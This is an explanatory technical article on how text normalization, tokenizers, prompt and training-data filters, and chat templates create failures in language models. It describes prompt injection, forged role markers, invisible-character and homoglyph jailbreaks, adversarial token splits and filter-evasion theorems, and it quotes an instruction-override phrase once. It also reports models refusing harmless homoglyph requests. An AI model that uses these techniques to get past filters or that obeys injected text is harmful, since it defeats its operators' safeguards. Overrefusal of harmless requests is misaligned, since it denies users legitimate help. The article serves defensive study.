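# Tokenizers, text normalization, data filters and chat templates as sources of failure in language models

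## How text reaches a language model, and where it can go wrong

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of numbers and predicts the next one, so ordinary software must first convert text into numbers. That software may replace unusual characters with standard ones, check the message for unwanted content, and add labels that show who is speaking. It then splits the text into tokens, the short pieces of text that make up the model's vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number, called a token id. The network receives only these ids. Before the model was trained, other software selected the documents it would learn from.

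All of these programs are preprocessing components. They are separate from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, although some filters contain a small neural classifier of their own. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that security researchers studying shared models have looked almost exclusively at the weights. But a well-trained model can still answer badly if a faulty component garbles its input, or follow an attacker's orders if a component presents the attacker's text as an instruction.

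### One conversation, step by step

A conversation on a small café's website might consist of two messages. The first is the owner's system message, which sets the assistant's behaviour: "Answer in one sentence." The second is a visitor's question, "Is the café open at ９?" The visitor's "café" came from a document that stored the é as a plain e followed by a separate accent character, and the 9 came from a Japanese keyboard, in the wide form that lines up with Japanese characters.

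The Unicode standard gives every character a number called a code point. Programmers write code points in base sixteen after "U+", so the plain e is U+0065 and the separate accent is U+0301. An encoding, usually UTF-8, then turns each code point into one or more bytes. UTF-8 uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for the accent and three for the wide 9. The table shows what happens to the visitor's question from there. The system message contains only basic Latin characters, which normalization does not change.

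| Step | Result | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text as sent | Is the café open at ９? (é in two parts, wide 9) | 23 code points, 26 bytes |
| Normalization, mild form (NFC) | The same, with é as one character | 22 code points, 25 bytes |
| Normalization, strong form (NFKC) | Is the café open at 9? (ordinary 9) | 22 code points, 23 bytes |
| Prompt filter with one forbidden word, "espresso" | No match, so the text passes unchanged | as before |
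| Chat template | A marker for the start of the text, a marker that opens an instruction, the system message, two line breaks, the question, a marker that closes the instruction | one sequence |
| Tokenizer | 1, 3, 811, 528, 557, 940, 512, 530, 530, 402, 519, 655, 571, 588, 545, 609, 517, 4 | 18 token ids |

The ids 1, 3 and 4 are the real ids of the three markers in the second version of the tokenizer from Mistral AI, a French developer, and are taken from its *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*. The other fifteen ids are made up and stand for ordinary pieces of text such as "Answer", " caf" and "é". The layout also follows Mistral's format, which has no separate place for a system message, so the software puts that message in front of the user's. The first version of the tokenizer put it before the first user message of the conversation, and later versions put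 it before the last one. These positions are the same in this example but differ in a longer chat.

Other systems order these steps differently. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes software for running them, builds normalization into the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists the steps as normalizing the text, splitting it into words, splitting the words into tokens with ids, and finally adding any special tokens. In such a system, the chat template has usually run before normalization starts. The normalizer is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Components*, so some systems have none. A prompt filter can run at any point in this process.

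The order of filtering and normalization affects the outcome. Suppose the owner adds "café", spelled with the single character é, to the filter's list, and a text spells the word with an e plus an accent. If the filter runs after normalization, it finds the word. If it runs before, it finds no match, and normalization then converts the word to the spelling on the list.

### Normalization, look-alikes and invisible characters

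The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence between characters or sequences of characters. Canonical equivalents should always look and behave alike, as with the two ways to store é. Compatibility equivalence is looser and includes pairs that may look different, such as the wide 9 and the ordinary 9. The normalization form NFC removes only canonical differences. It breaks every character into its smallest parts, puts the accents into a fixed order, and rejoins the parts wherever Unicode has a single character for the combination. NFKC works the same way but also breaks up compatibility characters in the first step. This can destroy meaning, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

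Programs that normalize pieces of text separately and join them later can also produce text that is not normalized. If one piece ends in e and the next begins with a combining accent, both pieces are in NFC, but the joined string is not.

Neither form merges homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) and the Latin a (U+0061) are separate letters, each in ordinary use in its own alphabet, so "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters passes through NFKC unchanged. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes a way to detect such strings by comparing their "skeletons". To make a skeleton, the software decomposes the string, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alike group, and decomposes the result again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match.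 The method is better suited to comparing strings than to cleaning text. The Consortium likens a skeleton to a hash code, unfit for display, and cautions that a search for strings with look-alikes in other alphabets will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words, such as "scope", because Cyrillic letters can spell something that looks just like it.

The look-alike table and NFKC also disagree on some characters, which the blogger paultendo lists in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, NFKC turns the long s of old books (ſ) into s, the letter it represents, while the look-alike table turns it into f, the letter it resembles.

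A human reviewer cannot spot invisible characters by reading the text. These characters fall into three families, and the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes a proper use for each.

Zero-width characters control spacing and joining. The zero width space marks where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other languages that put no visible spaces between words. The zero width joiner and non-joiner determine whether neighbouring letters connect, which can change a word's meaning. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, six letters spell "names", but adding a non-joiner after the fourth changes the meaning to "a letter" (correspondence). The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a joiner.

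Variation selectors follow a character and specify one of its approved appearances, such as the colour emoji version of a symbol or a particular form of a Mongolian letter. The Unicode Consortium lists the valid combinations. A selector in any other combination has no visible effect, so an ordinary letter followed by a string of selectors looks like the letter alone.

Tag characters are an invisible copy of the basic Latin characters. Unicode added them to label the language of a passage, deprecated them when that proved complicated and unnecessary, and later brought most of them back for emoji. The Scottish flag emoji, for instance, is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a region code. Because tag characters cover the whole basic alphabet, people can also use them to write hidden sentences, a trick known as ASCII smuggling.

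Graves (2026) notes in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that people see only the visible text, while the hidden characters can reach the model as tokens. Deleting every invisible character is risky because, as Graves points out, careless stripping of zero-width characters would damage Indic scripts and many emoji. NFKC leaves all three families of invisible characters in place.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

A tokenizer splits text using a vocabulary, which its developer builds beforehand by running an algorithm over a large sample of text. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* names byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and Unigram as the three most common algorithms.

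Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary has reached the size the developer wants. Here is a sample of nine words in which "tea" occurs four times, "team" twice and "seat" three times:

| | tea (4) | team (2) | seat (3) | Most frequent pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
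| Start | t, e, a | t, e, a, m | s, e, a, t | e + a, 9 times |
| After one merge | t, ea | t, ea, m | s, ea, t | t + ea, 6 times |
| After two merges | tea | tea, m | s, ea, t | (stop here) |

The vocabulary now consists of five letters plus "ea" and "tea". To encode a new word, the tokenizer replays the merges in the order it learned them. "Steam" starts as five letters, the first merge makes s, t, ea, m, and the second makes s, tea, m. This last result is the canonical split, the one the tokenizer normally produces. Other splits, such as s, t, ea, m, also spell the word with valid tokens, and their number grows quickly with the length of the string. If a log stores only text, readers can't tell from it which split the model received.

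The example also shows how a homoglyph changes a model's input. In "teа" with a Cyrillic а, neither merge applies, so the tokenizer uses smaller pieces and the model receives several rare tokens instead of one common one.

WordPiece, which Google used for its BERT model, also merges pairs but ranks them differently. In the usual description, it divides the count of the pair by the product of the counts of its two parts, which favours pieces that rarely occur apart. In the sample above, e + a scores 9 ÷ (9 × 9), or about 0.11. If the sample also contained a single "quiz", the pair q + u would score 1 ÷ (1 × 1) = 1 and merge ahead of e + a, even though it occurs once and e + a occurs nine times. To encode a word, WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what follows, and so on, without using the history of merges.

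Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a vocabulary that is far too large. It assigns each token a probability, then removes the tokens whose loss lowers the probability of the sample text the least, until the vocabulary is small enough. To encode a string, it compares ways to split the whole string and chooses the one whose token probabilities have the highest product. If "tea" has probability 0.05 and "t" and "ea" have 0.1 each, Unigram keeps "tea" as one token, because 0.05 is greater than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

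Tokenizers treat spaces as text, and in many vocabularies "open" and " open" are separate tokens with unrelated ids. SentencePiece, the library used by Mistral's older tokenizers, adds a space in front of every string it encodes. The newer Tekken tokenizer doesn't, so Mistral AI, which calls the whitespace "of extreme importance", had to publish a different template for it.

### Reserved tokens, role markers and chat templates

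A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like any other language model of its type. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* treats this as the central point for anyone who works with chat models. The model distinguishes speakers only because its developer trained it on text with role markers, which are strings or tokens that show who is speaking or where a turn begins and ends. These markers can differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which marks the start and end of each user message, and Zephyr-7B, which puts a label before every speaker's turn.

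The chat template is the program that adds the markers. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language for filling in text, which has conditions and loops. A typical template goes through the messages, wraps each in the markers for its role, and stops with an error if user and assistant messages don't alternate. Fogel and colleagues stress that the template runs on every call to the model. In a GGUF file, a common format for sharing open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), the template is stored with the weights and the tokenizer, so anyone who repackages the model can also change the template.

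A developer can represent a marker as ordinary text or as a reserved token, whose id the tokenizer keeps for structure. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains why the company switched from the first method to the second. Its first tokenizer treated markers as ordinary text, which wasted tokens, at about three per marker, and let users type the same characters in the middle of a message. From the second version on, each marker has been a reserved token. Mistral AI argues that users can never inject such a token, because it exists only as an id and no typed string corresponds to it. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the same use of reserved tokens in Gemma models.

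This argument holds for software that encodes each message separately and inserts the marker ids itself, as Mistral's own library does. Hugging Face's transformers library can instead use the template to produce one long string, with the markers spelled out, and then have the tokenizer convert the whole string to ids. The tokenizer then has to recognize markers by their spelling, and it may recognize a copy that came from a user or a web page. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, give an example from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The twelve characters of its start-of-turn marker can become one reserved id or six ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same bytes, and the server's tokenizer determines which the model receives. A forged marker is one written by someone who controls only message content.

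### The filters that come before training

Training-data filters are part of a separate process that happens months or years before anyone sends the model a message. A developer typically starts with a huge copy of the public web, extracts the text from the pages, removes duplicates and then applies the filters. Some filters are simple rules, such as discarding every page that contains a word from a blocklist. Others are classifiers that score each page for quality or dangerous content, and the developer drops the pages on the wrong side of a threshold. The tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, and the model trains on those.

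Mistakes in filtering training data are harder to notice and fix than mistakes in a prompt filter. When a prompt filter blocks a harmless question, the user notices and the operator can correct the rule the same day. But a pornography blocklist that contains the word "breast" also removes pages about breast cancer and recipes for chicken breast, and no error message reports the loss. The model learns less about those subjects, and repairing the gap may take another round of training. Filtering can also create a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training data. If the tokenizer's vocabulary came from unfiltered text, it may contain tokens for strings that the filters later removed, and the model will have had little training on them.

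### Accidents and attacks

Most of these failures happen because two components, or a component and a person, interpret the same input differently. In the café example, the filter and the tokenizer handled an accent differently. When a document contains invisible tag characters, a reviewer may approve it without seeing all the text the model receives.

Many mismatches are accidental. Chat templates normally supply the marker for the start of the text, and Hugging Face warns that some tokenizers then add a second one, which makes the model perform worse. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Mistral AI describes a subtler case in *Control Tokens*. A prompt that ends with "http" can cause errors in a model that learned "https" as one token, because its training data never contained "http" followed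 by a separate "s".

In an attack, someone looks for the mismatch and chooses input that triggers it. The mechanism may be the same as in an accident, but the risk is different. A fault that affects one message in a million by accident is a small nuisance, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model was meant to treat as data. In the direct form, the attacker types them into an application, for example to override the owner's system message. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and the user who asks the model to read it may be the victim. A preprocessing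 fault can help with either kind of attack. For example, invisible characters could get a forbidden request past a prompt filter or hide an instruction inside an invoice.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. This rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Zhan and colleagues explain that InjecAgent, a set of tests for prompt injection, counts an attack as successful once the model calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool response. AgentDojo, another set of tests, runs the whole task and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. If a model calls the email tool but gets the address wrong, the attack could therefore count as a success in InjecAgent but not in AgentDojo. The number of attempts also matters, because an attack that works on 10% of independent attempts has about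 a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can prove that no filter of a given kind will catch every bad input, but the proof rests on assumptions that a real system may not meet. Controlled experiments change one component and hold the rest fixed, which is the best way to establish a cause. Their results apply to the models and settings that the researchers picked, though, and developers replace models quickly. Surveys of public model files measure how widespread a weakness is among the files that people download, but not whether anyone has exploited it.

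A report of an attack on a deployed product shows that the attack worked at least once against real defences. It doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts. For closed systems, the developer's documents are often the only information about what happens between the text box and the model. They are good evidence of what the company says it does, but much weaker evidence that its measures work.

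## What theory says about filters and tokenizers

### Counting the splits of a string

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are at most 2^(n−1) ways to split the string. The word "penguin" has six gaps and therefore at most 64 splits, of which a tokenizer normally produces one. In an example from *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025), the tokenizer of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] also consists of valid tokens and spells the same word.

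Most strings have fewer splits than the bound allows, because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. The earlier example vocabulary, with five single letters plus "ea" and "tea", allows only three of the 16 conceivable splits of "steam". Real vocabularies are much larger. In their slides on the same work, Geh and colleagues count 784 splits of one example string under Llama 2, and the number grows exponentially with length.

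A filter that searches for the ids of [p, enguin] will miss [peng, uin], and a long message has too many possible splits to list. Turning the ids back into text and tokenizing again restores the canonical split, but Geh and colleagues consider this a complete solution only if no two id sequences that matter decode to the same text. Most deployed tokenizers don't meet that condition. In Gemma 2, for example, the ids 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter q. Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs and Llama 3 has 309,862, so retokenizing can change legitimate input.

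Repairing a message by retokenizing it can also create a forged role marker. If the message quotes Qwen3's start-of-turn marker as six ordinary tokens, a standard tokenizer may replace them with the single reserved id.

An attacker can choose an unusual split of a text into tokens only if the service accepts token ids rather than just text. Geh and colleagues found that models still understand many unusual splits but refuse harmful requests written with them less reliably.

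### When the filter and the model read different things

A filter's decision can depend only on what the filter reads. Suppose a harmless input and a forbidden one look identical to the filter but reach the model as different inputs. Any fixed rule treats both the same way and is wrong about one of them. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because the two error rates always add up to 1. A filter that blocks with probability p wrongly blocks the harmless input with probability p and wrongly passes the forbidden one with probability 1 − p. A better classifier can't fix this either, because the information that distinguishes the inputs is lost before the classifier runs.

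This can happen when an operator normalizes a copy of each message for the filter but sends the original to the model. The operator may keep the original because NFKC can destroy meaning, but the filter then receives "25" whether the user wrote 25 or 2⁵. A quiz site that wants to allow the expression 2⁵ in hints but block the answer 25 can't do so with any rule applied to the normalized copy.

In the opposite case, inputs that look different to the filter become the same input for the model. The café's filter blocks the word "espresso". A visitor types it in full-width letters, the same wide style as the 9 in the earlier question, and NFKC turns these into ordinary letters. The result depends on which step runs first:

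| Order of steps | Filter reads | Filter's verdict | Model receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter, then NFKC | ｅｓｐｒｅｓｓｏ | pass | espresso |
| NFKC, then filter | espresso | block | nothing |

The raw text still contains all the information, so a correct filter could in principle run before normalization, but it would need a much longer list. Each of the eight letters can be ordinary or full-width, which gives 2^8 = 256 spellings, and the café's list contains only one. NFKC also converts other variants, such as circled letters, so even 256 entries would not be enough.

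A filter should check the text the model will receive, after the last step that can change it. Let N be all the processing applied to an input x before it reaches the model, and let F be the set of forbidden texts. The model receives N(x), so the filter should block x exactly when N(x) is in F. A filter that reads N(x) can test this directly, while one that reads x must also account for every detail of N, and an update to the normalizer can make it wrong.

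Programmers knew this rule long before language models. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the mistake of validating input before converting it to its standard form. In its example, a program accepts a file path only if it starts with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program ends up at the root of the file system. MITRE recommends converting first and validating afterwards. It also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second decoding can produce dangerous text after the check. According to *Unicode issues*, a chapter on Unicode programming, attackers used full-width characters to get past security checks in 2007.

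The rule is easy to break by accident because the last change to the text may happen inside the tokenizer. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* says the library applies a variant of NFKC by default, so a filter placed directly before such a tokenizer runs too early. An operator can run the tokenizer's normalizer before the filter, or decode the token ids and check the resulting text, but the decoded text doesn't show whether a marker was a reserved token or ordinary text with the same spelling.

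A word list can also be incomplete even when the order is correct. If the visitor writes "еspresso" with a Cyrillic е, the filter and the model receive the same text, but that spelling isn't on the list, and the model may still process it as the ordinary word.

### A guarantee against forged role markers

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) gives a positive result for role markers. In its setting, an attacker knows the chat template and controls the text of a message or a retrieved document, but cannot supply token ids. In the paper's notation, C is the set of reserved ids that the template uses, and E(t) is the ids that the tokenizer produces from a text t. The channel is unforgeable when no text the attacker could write produces a reserved id, that is, when E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every such t.

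A standard tokenizer fails this condition under the simplest attack, which is typing the marker in a message. It fails because the same function encodes the template, where a marker's spelling must become a reserved id, and the messages, where it must not.

Yang and colleagues use a separate procedure for each job. For messages, they make a modified copy of the tokenizer. Fast tokenizers look up added tokens, including role markers, in a table before the ordinary splitting algorithm runs. To make the copy, the researchers save the tokenizer, empty this table, remove the step that inserts markers for the start or end of a text, and reload it. The markers keep their ids, and the model keeps everything it learned about them, but no string maps to those ids any more, which explains the word "nameless".

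The software first fills the template with placeholders instead of the real messages, so any marker in the result must come from the template itself. It cuts the string at those markers and writes their ids directly. It encodes everything between two markers with the modified tokenizer, keeping template text and message text together in one run. A line break from the template and a line break at the start of a message may normally form a single token, so encoding them separately would give the model a sequence it rarely saw in training.

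Suppose the café's visitor ends a message by typing out the marker that closes an instruction. The tokenizer converts the template's own closing marker to the reserved id as usual, but it encodes the visitor's copy as a few ordinary tokens, and all the copy's characters still reach the model.

The proof is that, with the table empty, the splitting algorithm cannot produce an id that only the table could produce. This assumes that ordinary merges can't produce the reserved ids, but it doesn't require listing the strings an attacker might use. Filtering markers out of messages is harder because deleting one marker can create another. For example, deleting "ab" once from "aabb" leaves "ab". Mistral's library already encodes messages separately and inserts marker ids itself. The newer construction extends this approach to any chat template because it uses only the template's output.

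The guarantee covers only the conversion from text to ids. An attacker can still write "ignore the previous instructions" in plain language. The spelling of a marker also stays in the message, and in the researchers' experiments models often acted on text that merely looked like a marker. A caller who is allowed to send token ids can send the reserved ones. If a program later turns the prompt back into text and encodes it with a standard tokenizer, a marker spelled out in the message can again become a reserved id. The construction also assumes that the template is safe, so it doesn't protect against someone who has tampered with that file.

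### Filters that judge meaning

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, note that a simple program can check a text for banned phrases in a single pass and be right every time. The impossibility results apply instead to rules about what a text means or does. Many of these results are about filters on a model's output, but their logic is also relevant to prompt filters.

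Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that could produce any finite string, a policy has a perfect filter if and only if the policy is decidable. A perfect filter never blocks permitted text or lets forbidden text through, and a policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given text is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts.

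Whether a program obeys a rule about its behaviour is a standard example of an undecidable question, and *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this result to language models. Suppose a filter must enforce the rule "no programs that delete files". Someone can write a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then deletes a file. This program breaks the rule only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect filter would have to decide for every calculation whether it finishes, which no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

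Real computers have limited memory and real messages have limited length, so this result doesn't strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They add a theorem for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. If some outputs are permitted and others are forbidden, there is a code that turns any given forbidden text into a permitted one. The permitted text could therefore be a coded version of the forbidden text, and the filter can't determine whether the user has the key. By the second assumption, the permitted text must then be forbidden too. A consistent filter must therefore permit every output or none.

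Two permitted replies are enough for the attack. If the café's assistant may say only "open" or "closed", a visitor can tell it to use "open" for 1 and "closed" for 0, then ask for a hidden word one bit at a time. At eight bits per letter, "espresso" takes 64 questions. The attack works only if the model follows the scheme accurately and the input filter lets the instructions through. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a prompt can contain a program whose result is unknown until the program runs, but they do not claim the same theorem for input filters.

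Amer and colleagues conclude that a perfect filter exists when text length is limited, because any fixed set of forbidden texts is then finite and the filter can be a list of them, though an enormous one. This does not contradict the result of Glukhov and colleagues, because their forbidden set depends on what the recipient can decode.

A filter may also fail because it has too little computing time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve.

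In one such puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when a number r is squared t times in succession and the result is divided by n. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2^4 = 16. When t is large and n is a huge number with secret factors, the puzzle's maker can use this shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings in sequence.

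The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution, then gives a text generator the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random bits it normally uses to choose words. Because these look random, the resulting prompt looks like a harmless one. The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

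Related theorems show that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key, an attacker can get past any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. The researchers also prove a version for output filters, and one for filters that edit prompts, assuming a sufficiently robust method of watermarking text exists.

These theorems show that some models defeat all such filters, but not that any model in use does. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost over 60 million dollars. That is a reason to be careful, but their conclusion that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is broader than the proofs support, because a filter might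 still make a particular model safe enough for a particular use.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers software that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them. It treats prompts as points in a connected space, each with a risk score that changes smoothly. It proves that no rewriter can at once leave safe prompts unchanged, rewrite similar prompts similarly, and bring every prompt below the risk threshold. Safe prompts can come arbitrarily close to a prompt exactly on the threshold. Because the rewriter leaves those safe prompts unchanged and must rewrite similar prompts similarly, it has to leave the prompt on the threshold unchanged too. Proving that some clearly unsafe prompts remain unsafe after rewriting requires a further assumption about how steeply the risk rises.

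Bhatt and colleagues state that this theorem does not cover blocklists and yes-or-no classifiers, because they jump from "pass" to "block". Their version for finite sets of prompts is closer to ordinary text processing. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one, two different prompts must end up the same. For example, if a café's filter changes "One espresso, please" to "One coffee, please", the result is safe by the filter's standard, but the model can no longer distinguish an order for espresso from an order for coffee.

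### Worst cases and practical risk

An impossibility theorem guarantees at least one mistake, or infinitely many, but doesn't establish how often ordinary users will encounter them. Amer and colleagues show that the mistakes can be rare even when a policy is undecidable. For any model, some finite list of texts covers more than 99.9% of what it produces in ordinary use. A filter that passed only the permitted texts on that list would never let a forbidden text through, and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs. Such a filter is difficult to build because no single algorithm can correctly sort every possible list into permitted and forbidden texts.

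A low average error is less reassuring when attackers are looking for a filter's mistakes. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the filter handles everyone else. For example, if one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs 1,000 dollars, the loss is at least five cents per use, or 50,000 dollars per million uses. The same bound holds for decidable policies, so a filter with a simple word list can be riskier than one for an undecidable policy if attackers find its gaps more easily. The theorems don't give values for α, σ or λ in a real system, so these have to be measured.

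## Experiments with look-alike and invisible characters

A language model processes the character codes behind text, so its input can differ from what a person sees on the screen. Some experiments alter the codes of a visible request to test whether the model misinterprets it or fails to refuse it. Others add a second message in invisible characters to test whether the model follows it.

### Four changes that leave the screen the same

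The best-known study of such changes, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It sorts the changes into four classes, which the table illustrates with the word "open".

| Class | What the computer stores | Why the screen still shows "open" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible character | o, p, zero width space, e, n | The extra character has no shape and no width |
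| Homoglyph | Cyrillic о, then p, e, n | The Cyrillic and Latin letters look the same |
| Reordering | a right-to-left override, then n, e, p, o | The override makes the display run backwards |
| Deletion | o, p, x, backspace, e, n | The backspace removes the x from the display |

A tokenizer works on the stored characters, so each change gives the model a different sequence. Many models of the time replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" placeholder. An invisible character inside a word added a placeholder and could also break the word into fragments. A homoglyph produced either the placeholder or a rare token that the model had learned little about. In the table's last two examples, the model received "nepo" and "opxen", each with a control character added.

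Boucher and colleagues attacked five open models and three commercial ones, each built for a single task such as translation. They could see the models' outputs but not their weights. One of the models judges whether one sentence follows from another. With five changes per text, they got it to output a label of their choice in up to 80% of attempts. They aimed for each of its three labels in turn, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no changes. Against a model that picks out names in a text, the success rate reached 90.2%.

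Invisible characters had no effect on the name-finding model or on one that recognizes emotions. The researchers suspect that such characters were in these models' training data or that their tokenizers dropped them. Many current tokenizers can represent any byte, so they drop nothing. Deletions are the hardest of the four techniques to use because copying text from a screen usually omits the deleted letters, so the attacker has to send the raw characters directly to the model.

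In *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, Daniel and Pal (2024) tested fifteen chat models with prompts in decorative Unicode letters. Llama 2 70B mistook "Can you understand me", written in the double-struck letters used in mathematics, for a question about linear algebra, and GPT-3.5 responded to most letter styles with Python code. Several stronger models could read the letters but revealed confidential system prompts when they replied in the same style. Most of this evidence comes from single conversations, so it does not show how often these failures occur.

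### Whether altered characters get past refusals

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, tested seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. Sarabamoun used 15 techniques to disguise ten prompts that a model should refuse, for more than 2,800 attempts in total. Some techniques inserted invisible or look-alike characters. Others scrambled letters or encoded the whole text, for example in Base64, a format for writing any data in ordinary letters and digits.

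Zero-width characters succeeded in 54.2% of attempts and letters from other alphabets in 58.7%. Success rates varied much more between models than between techniques. The average was 85.5% for Mistral 7B and 18.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, against which invisible and other special Unicode characters succeeded only 4% of the time. Model size did not reliably predict the success rate. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, the one with 8 billion parameters averaged 40.0%, while those with 7 and 14 billion averaged 78.0% and 78.5%.

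These numbers don't show that the characters caused the failures, because Sarabamoun gives no results for the same ten prompts in plain text. A model that answers most harmful requests in plain text will also answer most disguised ones. The scoring relied mainly on keyword rules, with manual checks of doubtful cases, and such rules can misclassify a confused reply as compliant.

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, each written in plain text and in six altered forms. On average, the models complied with 22.87% of the plain requests, 17.20% of those with invisible characters and 16.87% of those with homoglyphs, so both alterations made them slightly less likely to comply.

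Most of the compliance came from Mistral 7B, which answered 91% of the plain requests. Its high score in the earlier study is therefore much less informative about special characters. The other four models together complied with 70 of 1,200 plain requests and 11 of 1,200 requests containing invisible characters.

Whatever the average effect, an attacker can benefit if altering the text gets some requests through that would otherwise fail. Maddula tested each request in both plain and altered forms, so these cases can be counted. With invisible characters, models gave 18 harmful answers to requests that the same model had not answered harmfully in plain text, but no longer gave 103 that they had given in plain text. For homoglyphs, the counts were 46 and 136. Chance explains some of these changes, because each model answered each prompt only once. The altered prompts also contained extra words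 or emoji, which may have affected the results.

When a model complies with fewer harmful requests written in homoglyphs, it may have recognized the harm, or it may be refusing everything in that format. To find out which, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and in homoglyphs. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In homoglyphs, it refused 99% of each. Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% in plain text to 91% in homoglyphs, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%.

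The homoglyph prompts included a note that the text was encoded. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same note with ordinary letters, they found that the note caused the effect on two of the four models and the characters caused it on a third. So an experiment on homoglyphs needs a plain-text baseline, harmless requests and a control for any wording around the disguised text. Most published attack rates come from experiments that lack at least one of these.

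Recognizing a single homoglyph is easier than reading a message made of them. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models often notice a homoglyph and restore the original character. It also reports exceptions, including a form of the digit 7 that people read easily but most of the popular models did not recognize. The test involved asking a model about the character, which is not quite the same as giving the model a problem that contains one.

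### Why one invisible character becomes several tokens

Variation selectors are characters that choose between approved appearances of a symbol. Unicode has 256 of them, which gives an attacker more characters to choose from than zero-width characters do. UTF-8 stores 240 of the selectors in four bytes each. Byte-pair encoding merges only bytes that often occur together, and the bytes of a variation selector hardly ever do in ordinary text. The tokenizer therefore splits the selector into very small pieces, often one token per byte.

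Variation selector number 50 (U+E0121) is encoded in UTF-8 as the bytes F3, A0, 84 and A1. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer turns it into the ids 175, 254, 226 and 94. Selector number 100 has the same first two ids, followed by 227 and 241. More than 90% of the selectors take four tokens each in the tokenizers of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They take three in Llama 3.1's tokenizer, where one token covers two of the bytes.

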